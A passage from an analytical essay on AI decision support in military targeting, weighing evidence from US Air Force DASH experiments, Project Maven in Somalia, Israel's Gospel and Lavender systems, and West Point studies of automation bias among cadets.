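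Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force, whose team led the series, gave The War Zone a more cautious account. He said the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while the crews took about 16 minutes to produce three. But some of the software's plans wouldn't have worked. In one kind of error, it chose a weapon with an infrared sensor when cloud would have blocked the sensor's view.

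DASH 2 therefore found a large gain in speed and none in accuracy. The tools could also produce more plans than an officer has time to review. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 plans for roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Reviewing 6,000 plans at ten seconds each would take an officer nearly 17 hours. The software would have to select a few to show, so the officer would again be reading a ranked list.

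In DASH 3, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on whole plans, called courses of action, for problems such as an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, and protecting a disabled Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, reports that the human planners took about 19 minutes and that 48 per cent of their plans were "viable and tactically valid". The machines were up to 90 per cent faster, and the best of them produced viable and valid plans 97 per cent of the time.

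Henley doesn't explain who scored the plans or by what rule. The article mentions risk, fuel, time, the mix of aircraft and their routes. These factors and General Claude's example of the infrared weapon suggest that a plan counted as workable if the chosen forces could get there in time and do the job. That is useful to know, but it doesn't help establish whether the truck in the yard is a launcher, because in these exercises somebody has already identified the target.

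Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind DASH, gave several reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026):

- The organisers deliberately took people outside their normal training and put them under pressure. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare.
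- Everyone got about 20 pages of briefing documents. People forgot or misremembered parts of them, and the software did not.
- The company behind the 97 per cent tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the narrative parts so that its software could read them.
- Drawing up courses of action is one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out, and none of the tools was ready for real operations.

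The headline comparison is also between the best of several tools and the human planners as a whole. A fairer comparison would include the average tool or the best human team. Weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, was a factor in DASH 3 only when the organisers announced an airfield closure or a delay.

Captain Steven Mohan, who took part in DASH 2, said it showed how teaming could help "without losing operator judgment". To test that, the Air Force could slip bad plans in among the good ones and count how many the officers rejected. Neither official account reports such a test. Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen began DASH 3 as a sceptic and came to trust the tools, calling some of their plans "80% solutions" that people could build on. Her attitude sounds healthy, but rising trust is calibrated only if it rises more for good tools than for bad ones, and a participant's impression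 can't show whether it did.

Two further events in 2026 added little on this point. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*, reported in July that Ohlund said early results from a May experiment pointed to much faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way. Edwards (2026), in *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment*, describes an event with a joint Air Force and Space Force crew. Elizabeth Frost, who leads DASH for the Air Force Research Laboratory, said afterwards that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's mental resources. This is probably the best argument that speed helps judgement, since a planner who saves 18 minutes on the routine work could use them to ask whether the target is right, though the commander could also use them for the next target.

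### Faster threat warnings for aircrews

Lieutenant General Michael Conley, the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command, told a Senate committee on 12 May that AI now gets threat warnings into cockpits within seconds (Seck, 2026, *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*). He said that on the first day of the war with Iran, a small team saw that Reaper drones and other aircraft were in danger. Much of the intelligence about Iranian threats was Top Secret, and people had to convert it to a lower classification before it could go to a cockpit. The team had AI "bots" do this instead.

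At 300 miles an hour, an aircraft covers 100 to 150 miles in the 20 to 30 minutes the old process took, so the time saved could easily determine whether it flies into missile range. Conley said data indicated the tool had "saved a lot of aircraft" in 60 days but did not present the data at the hearing. Iran had shot down two American aircraft by then, and nobody has published an estimate of how many it would have hit without the tool.

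The gain in speed seems real and is the easiest kind to defend, because a false warning usually leads to a detour, whereas a false target label can kill people. A pilot who hears of a threat earlier also has more time to think. A quick report from elsewhere might have given the Patriot crew the independent check it lacked in 2003. But Conley's example gives little evidence of how well people check machines. Conley described putting people "on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time", meaning that they supervised the transfers and no longer handled each one.

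### Civilian harm in Somalia after Maven arrived

Advocates also say that AI makes targeting more accurate and so reduces civilian deaths. In *Maven's dawn*, a study for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked for evidence of this in Somalia, where Project Maven's computer vision arrived in December 2017. The table below gives the main figures from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), with a calculation added in the last row.

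| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes reported to have killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about nine in 64 to about 31 in 153, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

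So a targeting system could leave each decision as good as before and still raise the number of deaths. Shereshevsky has the same worry. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but don't require them, and armed forces have often held back, partly because they couldn't find or strike everything. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. Every strike on those targets might be lawful. Shereshevsky's argument is theoretical rather than empirical, but it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks good judgement on each target is enough.

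The Airwars figures can't show that Maven caused the rise in Somalia. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump reportedly declared parts of the country "areas of active hostilities". According to The Intercept (2020), this removed a rule that had required near certainty before a strike. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Amnesty International's counts, reported by the Mail & Guardian, were already rising, from 14 strikes in 2016 to at least 35 in 2017 and 47 in 2018. AFRICOM, the US command for Africa, said the reason was that Somali forces had become more capable and were finding more targets (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019).

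The records are another difficulty. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. If the later researchers were better or worse at finding deaths, the comparison would change. Outsiders also cannot compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that didn't, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

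These problems also weaken the case for Maven. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) concludes that there is no evidence that AI reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is true of the Somali data, though the looser rules could be hiding a modest improvement. The result cannot be applied directly to the Maven of 2026, because today's models are very different. The first models correctly detected objects less than 30 per cent of the time in new terrain with uncertain conditions, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, cited by Bot Mutiny. However, the public has no comparable record of strikes for judging today's models.

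A Palantir spokesperson replied to the study by calling Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not dispute the figures in the quoted remarks. The Intercept's article carried no response from the Pentagon. Years earlier, AFRICOM had rejected similar claims. In its *U.S. Africa Command Statement on Amnesty International Report*, it found no civilian casualties in 13 allegations, citing intelligence methods that outside groups don't have. After a further review, it admitted civilian deaths in *U.S. Africa Command commander-directed review reveals civilian casualties* (2019). By 2020 it had accepted a total of four, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*, all from strikes in the two years for which Airwars counts at least 79. Outsiders now have even less information, because AFRICOM stopped publishing assessments of civilian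 harm in 2025, according to DeCamp (2026), in *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*.

Shabibi also describes a strike in which Maven's role is known. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, most American surveillance was focused on his compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, which is the kind of help its advocates promise, but someone still had to decide who was in it. The ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat, on his way home from an olive press, lost an arm, and two of his friends died. The military rejected Barakat's claim and never released the results of a second review, so it isn't publicly known what the commander checked before ordering the strike.

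## The view that commanders' choices matter more than the display

The first two views are about the person at the screen, while the third is about the orders that person works under. Suppose a sceptical, well-trained analyst has 20 seconds to look at the truck in the yard and an order to accept any label that scores above 75 per cent. The analyst will approve a label above that score even if they doubt it. Commanders decide how many targets a unit must produce, how many people review them, how many errors are acceptable and how many civilians a strike may kill. If this view is right, those decisions largely determine what their subordinates can question.

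In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) quotes Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm. Lewis thinks that whether a human or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that Israel's targeting software might have been a useful start if the army had employed enough analysts to examine every recommendation.

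### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, is the main case. The Israeli army used a program called Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) to suggest buildings and other sites as targets. Another program, Lavender, reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned the habits of known members, such as changing phones often or sharing a WhatsApp group with a militant, and looked for the same habits in other people.

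In +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants, most of them junior. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender had identified 90 per cent of them correctly. The army then let officers adopt the lists without looking at the raw intelligence.

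The one remaining check on junior suspects was for an officer to listen and find out whether the marked person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer, B., said this took about 20 seconds and described having "zero added value as a human". A separate look at civilian harm followed.

Automation bias doesn't seem to explain most of Lavender's mistakes, which B. said came from phones changing hands. A Hamas member would give his phone to a son or a brother, and the army would bomb the wrong man at home. The check only confirmed that the target was male, so an alert officer who distrusted the software and did the check perfectly would still have approved the strike.

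### A 10 per cent error rate

Ten per cent of 37,000 is 3,700 people, but this isn't a count of wrongful deaths, because the army didn't strike everyone on the list. The 10 per cent figure is also not very reliable. The sample was big enough (with 300 names, chance alone would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 per cent), but it measured whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's ministries and police. One source told +972 Magazine that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry.

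B. also said that on days with too few targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors were shouting for more. The lower threshold added police officers and civil defence workers to the list. Suppose 20,000 people score above the original threshold and 10 per cent of them are wrongly identified. Lowering it adds 17,000 more, of whom 30 per cent are wrongly identified. The list now has 7,100 errors, or 19 per cent, but everyone using it still thinks the system is 90 per cent accurate.

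*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides the use of such software into legal qualification, classification, and identification or location. This division helps to show how little B. controlled. By the time B. listened to a voice, other people had decided who counted as a Hamas operative, which data to train the software on and where to set the threshold.

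Staff who worked with Gospel described similar pressure. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) quotes a member of the army's target-production unit who worked from a checklist and had no time to examine a target in depth. The unit believed its superiors judged it "according to how many targets we manage to generate", so a soldier who stopped to question a target would look unproductive.

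### What the Israeli military disputes

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects much of this. It calls it "completely false" that these systems select targets autonomously or that it uses them to strike in breach of international law (IDF, 2024, last updated October 2026). It describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being in it is not enough to make someone a target. It says its procedures require an analyst to examine each suggestion from Gospel independently, an authorised intelligence officer to approve the target, and an operational commander to decide whether to strike. They also require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike.

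In a reply to the Guardian, the military also denied using AI that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture that +972 Magazine obtained, in which the head of the data science centre in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, described a system that ranked people by their similarity to known militants. The officer said that the unit then chose the threshold for attack, and that people make the final decisions.

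Most of the remaining disagreement is about practice. The military describes what its procedures require, while the unnamed officers describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if commanders suspended the procedures or units ignored them. But the officers' accounts are hard to reconcile with each other. One said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, while others said that permission to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war. *Israel's Targeting AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, doubts that Gospel was as sophisticated and autonomous as reports suggested. If it was cruder, the rules for checking it mattered even more.

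The Washington Post gave a more mixed picture in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people. In the early days of the war, about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours, so B.'s 20 seconds can't be taken as typical of the whole system. But the Post also reported that the army had required two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one when the war began. Some poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division attacked people without any confirmation. Another person told the Post that at times the only check was that the target was male. This supports B.'s account, although readers can't tell whether the two outlets interviewed some of the same people.

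A shortage of staff doesn't explain a 20-second check, even though the soldiers had other work and the army was in a hurry. By a rough estimate, 30 of the 300 soldiers working 12 hours a day could have spent ten minutes on each of Lavender's 37,000 names in about 17 days. All 300 could have spent an hour on each in about ten days. One intelligence source gave +972 Magazine a simpler explanation, that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

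### The same software under different orders

If commanders' choices matter most, results should change when the orders change but the software doesn't. This seems to have happened in Gaza. Within weeks, the confirmation rule went from two human sources to one, and sometimes to none. B. said the limit on civilian deaths for each junior militant was 15 in the first week and then fell to five, which made attacks "really difficult" because a whole family might be at home. The limit later rose again.

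The army eventually stopped marking large numbers of junior militants for bombing at home. The sources attributed this partly to American pressure, and one mentioned a wish to save bombs. But by then Israel had destroyed or damaged most homes in Gaza, so the tracking software was less useful.

In the American campaign against the Islamic State, by comparison, the limit on expected civilian deaths for a low-level commander was typically zero, according to General Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the campaign. He said that a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command. Under a limit of zero, a list of junior militants at home with their families would be almost useless, however quickly the software produced it.

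A soldier's account in the Post shows how little good judgement can achieve under a bad rule. The soldier's unit had to estimate civilian harm for a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza. Analysts counted the phones connecting to a nearby cell tower, used that count to estimate how many people were present, and divided the estimate by the district's estimated population. If the result was 25 per cent or less, the software showed a green light and a commander could consider the strike.

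If the software detects 2,000 people in a district of 10,000, the result is 20 per cent, which is green. If half of those who stayed are children without phones, the true figure is 40 per cent, and the average still doesn't show which buildings they are in. Training against automation bias would not have helped the soldier, who already saw that the method missed people without phones and was stunned by how crude it was.

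### Standing orders to trust the system

According to +972 Magazine's sources, the army asked officers to treat Lavender's classification of a person essentially as an order. Under that policy, even an officer in B.'s position with no automation bias could know that one name in ten was wrong and still approve the next, because superiors had already accepted that error rate. Another source said, "Mistakes were treated statistically."

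Some officers thought this was reasonable. B. trusted the statistics more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. B. has a point, since grief and anger can distort judgement badly. But that only justifies using the machine's score to check the soldier's judgement, and doesn't explain why nobody should check the machine.

The Patriot crews of 2003 had also learned to trust their system, but they had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was coming at them. A man asleep at home poses no immediate threat to the officer reviewing his name, so the officer's deadline comes mostly from the commander.

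Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that an armed force that deliberately shortens the time for verification can't use lack of time as an excuse for skipping legally required precautions. This affects what counts as "feasible" under Article 57. A commander who ordered 300 targets for one day has a weak defence if he says there was no time to check them.

The sources say the order in Gaza removed the requirement to check the intelligence, but not that it prohibited checking. Individuals still had some freedom, and they didn't always use it to slow the targeting. One source added about 1,200 people to a system that tracked when targets came home, "totally of my own accord", because the number of attacks had fallen. Looking back, this source called it a serious decision and said that senior officers weren't making such choices. So "commanders' choices" has to include those of fairly junior officers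 who know what their superiors want.

### Strike counts and review time

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their strikes on Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. People often cite this rate as evidence that nobody could have reviewed the strikes properly, but 86 seconds would equal the review time only if a single team examined the targets one after another on the day itself. Twenty teams working in parallel would have had about 29 minutes for each target.

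The table gives the same calculation for Gaza, using the military's count for the first 35 days and a peak rate that the Israeli historian Adam Raz calculated for the Post. The figure of 20 teams is an assumption, since the real number isn't public.

| | Targets struck | Average gap | Time per target with 20 teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, first day | 1,000 | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Iran, first 38 days | 13,000 | 4 minutes 13 seconds | 84 minutes |
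| Gaza, first 35 days | 15,000 | 3 minutes 22 seconds | 67 minutes |
| Gaza, at the peak | 2 a minute | 30 seconds | 10 minutes |

Planners had also prepared many of the Iranian targets beforehand. Klare reports that the White House's total for the 38 days included 1,450 industrial targets, and factories don't move. If 20 teams had worked eight hours a day for 60 days before the war, they could have spent more than nine hours on each of the first 1,000 targets. But that work goes out of date, so someone still has to check shortly before the strike whether the building has a new use. A mobile launcher that a drone has just found may get only a few minutes of checking in total.

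Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, so if they rejected half of what they saw, the 29 minutes would fall to about 14. A team may also use less time than it has. The Gaza figures work out to 67 minutes per target over the first 35 days, but B. spent 20 seconds on each name.

Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review targets in Iran is "exceedingly small". He may be right, but he gave no figures. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to publish how long reviewers spent on each target and how many they rejected, because a strike count shows neither.

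### When lawful targets stop running out

Better review would catch more wrong targets, but it would not address Shereshevsky's worry that AI will find so many lawful targets that armies stop holding back. Shereshevsky developed this argument with Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem.

Legal review is unlikely to prevent this, because a lawyer compares harm with military advantage for one attack at a time. Suppose each strike is likely to kill one civilian, and the lawyer rightly finds this proportionate every time. In Shereshevsky's example, civilian deaths would rise from about 100 a year to more than 18,000, and nobody would be asked to approve the total.

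Evidence from Gaza gives some support to the idea that a shortage of targets used to hold armies back. Intelligence sources told +972 Magazine that the Israeli air force, hitting 100 to 200 targets a day, ran out of ones with military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. In 2023 it hit almost 430 a day for 35 days and kept going. An officer who worked with Lavender said that "the targets never end", so when a strike fell through, you moved on to the next target.

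But software wasn't the only source of new targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that Gospel produced 100 targets a day in 2021, whereas the army had previously produced 50 a year. At that rate, Gospel would have supplied only 3,500 of the 15,000 targets in those 35 days. Of the 2,687 targets that Israel bombed in the first five days, 1,329 were what the army calls "power targets", a category that includes high-rises and public buildings. Commanders can widen such a category without AI. Sources said the army hit power targets mainly to frighten civilians into putting pressure on Hamas, while the army said the targets had military uses.

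Targets can run out even with Maven. According to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Admiral Brad Cooper of US Central Command had told Washington by July 2026 that the target list for Iran was mostly exhausted. A commander in that position can stop or accept weaker targets. B.'s account of the moving threshold describes the second choice, so a shortage of targets limits strikes only if commanders choose to stop.

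As one remedy, Shany and Shereshevsky suggest that the law could presume an AI-assisted strike illegal if it would kill more than a fixed number of civilians, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule might encourage fighters to hide among civilians. A fixed limit can also become permission to kill up to that number of civilians. A source told +972 Magazine that under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", officers could strike every target if the strike was expected to kill five civilians or fewer. A security official said that before the war, strikes on houses in that category were not always approved.

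Shereshevsky acknowledges that nobody knows whether there would have been much less destruction without the software. Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America argues the opposite, that finding enemy forces faster shortens a war and saves lives. The Iran war does little to support this, since the fighting was still going on almost nine months after the first strikes, but it might have lasted even longer without AI.

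### Software bought to raise the tempo

Critics of the third view reply that nobody can separate the display from the tempo, because armed forces buy the software to go faster. They have good evidence. In a book written under a pen name before he took command of Unit 8200, Yossi Sariel described people as a "bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. On his account, human review is part of the problem the software is meant to solve. Brennan, writing for the Washington Institute, says that the US military has invested for decades in reducing the people and time it needs to find targets.

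*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes a scenario in which the system's output determines how many items each officer in a headquarters must monitor, regardless of how many officers there are. In this scenario, officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is heaviest.

Suppose that software nominates 300 targets a day, and ten officers working ten hours each need 30 minutes per target. They can review 200 a day. The commander can cap the list at 200, bring in five more officers, or cut the review to 20 minutes. That choice is the commander's, though the critics are right that there would be no queue without the software. If the army bought the software to save staff, the commander is less likely to bring in more officers.

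The psychological evidence also counts against the third view, because giving people more time doesn't guarantee that they will check. Skitka's students followed most of the wrong instructions even though they had accurate gauges in front of them. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, a 30-second limit did not clearly change how often people accepted a wrong answer. A commander could allow half an hour per target, and officers might still accept what the screen shows without checking it.

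A badly designed display can also prevent a commander from checking a recommendation, even if they want to. Former officials told The Washington Post that Israeli analysts could double-click to see the information behind a prediction, but that reports to senior commanders didn't show whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. Slowing the war down would not have given commanders that information. Somebody had to ask for the reports to include it, and Lewis says that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

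## Do soldiers follow wrong machine advice?

For decades, researchers studied automation bias mainly in students, pilots and other civilians. In 2026, two research teams published experiments on military personnel. At West Point, the US Army's officer academy, cadets who got wrong advice from an AI switched to the wrong answer about one time in 12, less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. In Israel, military personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than from human analysts.

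Both results are evidence against the fear that soldiers will approve whatever a machine proposes, but they are weaker evidence that soldiers judge well. The cadets sorted pictures of aircraft in a short survey, and the Israeli results concern how readily people approve strikes, not how often they are right to do so.

### The West Point experiment

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a survey of cadets on a compulsory international relations course. In May 2025, the researchers invited 529 cadets, and 236 finished. The survey took most of them about 12 minutes, and they earned a tiny bonus towards their course mark for completing it. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 of the 9,000 adults whom Horowitz and Kahn had tested on the same task in 2022, choosing those who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

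Everyone first learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and found out immediately whether each answer was right. Then came ten test rounds, with a limit of ten or seven seconds and parts of the aircraft obscured. Each round went like this:

1. The participant looked at the aircraft and chose "friendly" or "enemy".
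2. A recommendation arrived from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The message added that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing.
3. The participant saw their own first answer again and could keep it or change it.

In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation and their first answer stood. In the other rounds, the researchers randomised the adviser, the description of its testing and whether the advice was right. Half the advice was wrong, including half the advice from advisers described as well tested.

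A cadet might correctly identify an aircraft as friendly by matching its tail and wing tips to the guide, then change the answer to "enemy" after an AI that has supposedly been tested extensively labels it that way. Kahn and colleagues count that change as automation bias. They counted only the first five rounds, in which a careful look was enough to identify the aircraft. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden, so participants could not check the advice.

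| Easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| "Rejected" correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages for the cadets are misleading because of their denominators. They give the impression that the cadets almost never followed bad advice but rejected nearly half of the good advice.

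### Checking the denominators

Each cadet saw five easier aircraft, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice. The 236 cadets should therefore have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9), and the table's total is 516. The same calculation for the civilians gives 1,560, and the table's total is 1,592. The appendix doesn't explain these totals, but they must include nearly every easier round with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

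The 3.9 per cent is too low as a measure of how people respond to wrong advice, because it includes rounds where the advice was right. Only about half of the 516 rounds, or about 258, had wrong advice. Twenty mistakes in 258 rounds is 7.8 per cent. For the civilians, 143 in 796 is 18.0 per cent. These figures are close to the 8.3 and 18.2 per cent in the bottom row, which come from a statistical model that Kahn and colleagues ran only on rounds with wrong advice. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes towards it.

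The higher figures are the better measure, but they still slightly understate how often the AI talked people out of a right answer, because they include people whose first answer was wrong. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice aircraft right. If they did as well in the easier rounds, they gave up about 10 per cent of their right answers when the AI disagreed. The civilians got only 52 per cent right in practice and, on the same assumption, gave up about 35 per cent. Counting only right first answers would therefore probably widen the gap between the groups, in the cadets' favour.

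The "rejection" figures have a worse problem in that they probably include every round in which the AI was right and the cadet kept the same answer. A cadet who answered "friendly" and kept that answer after the AI agreed would then be counted as averse to algorithms. The cadets received correct advice in about 258 rounds, and the table counts 229 of them as rejections. If those were all real rejections, the cadets' first answers must have been wrong in at least 89 per cent of the 258 rounds, which is hard to believe of people who got 77 per cent right in practice.

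Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. They still conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias and that the cadets were no less prone to it than the civilians, but the published counts don't support either conclusion.

The real rate can only be estimated roughly. If 229 of 258 answers stayed the same, the cadets changed about 29 answers after correct advice. With 77 per cent of first answers right, about 59 were wrong, so the cadets rejected correct advice about half the time that it could have helped them. The civilians changed about 78 answers. If 48 per cent of their first answers were wrong, as during practice, they rejected about 80 per cent of the helpful advice. But if practice had taught them to get 80 per cent right,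 they also rejected about half. The result depends almost entirely on how many first answers were right, and Kahn and colleagues could settle the question by publishing that number.

In the paper's summary statistics, the overall rate of switching in all rounds with advice is 14 per cent for cadets and 23 per cent for civilians, but its discussion gives 6.5 and 11.6 per cent without explaining the difference. Cadets switch at a little over half the civilian rate in both sets of figures, so the comparison between the groups still holds, but the exact rates are too uncertain to rely on.

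### Training, selection or skill?

The experiment reported in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) compared people who had been at West Point with people who hadn't. It didn't train anyone, and the two groups differ in many ways besides what they have learned about AI, so the headline's claim about training is optimistic.

The most obvious difference between the civilians and the cadets is skill at the task. The civilians' score of 52 per cent in practice was barely above the 50 per cent expected from choosing "friendly" or "enemy" at random. Someone who is guessing has a good reason to take advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests, and can't know that its advice is random. The cadets could mostly identify the aircraft, so they had better reason to rely on their own judgement.

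The cadets still perform better after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five practice aircraft are a crude test of skill, so the result probably still reflects some of the difference in ability.

The cadets also knew more about AI, scoring nearly twice as high on a short knowledge quiz, and were more sceptical of its accuracy. When Kahn and colleagues asked whether AI is on balance more accurate than humans, civilians who agreed outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points. Among the cadets, those who disagreed led by 6.9 points. But in the model, neither a person's background in AI nor their beliefs about it predicted whether they followed wrong advice. Whatever made the cadets less likely to follow it doesn't seem to be anything those questions measured.

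Timing may also matter. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and the cadets took it in 2025. By then, the cadets had had more than two years to see chatbots give wrong answers in confident language, which may have affected whether they trusted an AI's advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that the timing is harmless because identifying an aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer but less convincing for the decision to trust the advice.

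The paper is more cautious than the headline, and says the researchers "cannot definitively prove" that training made the difference. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". Skitka's study is better evidence that training helps because the researchers gave the lesson about automation errors to only some participants, although the participants were students.

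The cadet result also rests on just 20 mistakes, and the average cadet received wrong AI advice on an easy aircraft only about once. The model's estimates range from 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for civilians. These ranges don't overlap, so the difference between the groups is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### What the 2024 study adds

Horowitz and Kahn's earlier study (2024) is the main evidence that knowledge of AI helps. It used representative samples from seven countries, including the United States, Japan and Sweden, plus samples of city-dwellers from China and Russia. Its best-known finding is the curve already described, in which over-reliance is highest among people with a little experience of AI. In the full sample, people also switched their answers more often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested.

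The curve needs careful interpretation because Horowitz and Kahn placed people on it using an index that gave two-fifths of the weight to experience with AI, two-fifths to familiarity and only one-fifth to knowledge. They could hardly have given knowledge more weight, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly. So the people at the far end of the curve had mostly used AI tools and heard a lot about them, but few could have explained how machine learning works.

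Even at West Point, only 33 of the 236 cadets answered both questions correctly. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets did better partly because they started with stronger backgrounds in AI. If so, the cadets with the strongest backgrounds should have made the fewest mistakes. The model showed no clear sign of this, but with so few mistakes to analyse, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect.

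### Trusting the label

Cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5 per cent) as when they were not (4.6 per cent). Civilians switched at almost the same rate in both cases (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret the cadets' response to evidence of reliability as a sign of calibrated trust.

Cadets who trusted the well-tested adviser more were relying on its description, because it was wrong exactly as often as the untested one. Relying on a description is often reasonable in real life, since an officer can't personally test a targeting system. But the test report may come from the vendor, or the tests may have been run on a desert range when the war is in a city. The experiment couldn't show whether trust follows accuracy, because that would have required making one adviser more accurate than the other and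 letting people discover the difference.

Whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst made much less difference. Cadets switched in 6.5 per cent of rounds with AI advice and 6.1 per cent with human advice, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap among civilians (12.1 against 11.1 per cent) was also small and not statistically significant. People in this experiment seem to have been about as ready to abandon a correct answer on a human's bad advice as on an AI's, so special deference to machines doesn't explain why they switched.

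### Why earlier experiments found so much more bias

Students in Skitka's experiment followed 65 per cent of their aid's wrong instructions, and users of Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot followed about 80 per cent of the wrong answers they consulted. Cadets in the West Point study followed about 8 per cent of the wrong advice. The cadets may be better at rejecting wrong advice, but the study's civilians also followed far less of it than participants in the other two experiments, so differences in experimental design must explain much of the gap.

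The biggest difference is probably when people saw the advice. Everyone in the West Point experiment had to give an answer before seeing any, so changing it meant admitting a mistake. Skitka's students had not committed to an answer beforehand, and neither has an analyst who opens Maven and finds a yellow box already around a truck. The analyst sees the machine's answer first and has to find a reason to disagree. The cadets' 8 per cent may therefore show how well people do when they must think first, which command displays don't usually require.

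Skitka's students were also doing several tasks at once, so checking an instruction meant neglecting another task. The cadets were under time pressure but had only one task.

The machines also differed in accuracy. Skitka's aid had been right most of the time, which gave people a reason to stop checking, while the West Point AI was right half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A mistake by a targeting system that is right 95 times in 100 might therefore be more likely to mislead cadets than a mistake by the AI in the survey.

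A rate of 8 per cent could still be serious in a war. If a system proposed 1,000 targets and 50 of them were wrong, reviewers who followed wrong advice at the cadets' rate would let about four through, and at the civilians' rate about nine. Both figures assume that the reviewer can see what is wrong, as the cadets could in the easier rounds. Identifying a truck under netting is more like the harder rounds, which the researchers left out because nobody could check the advice.

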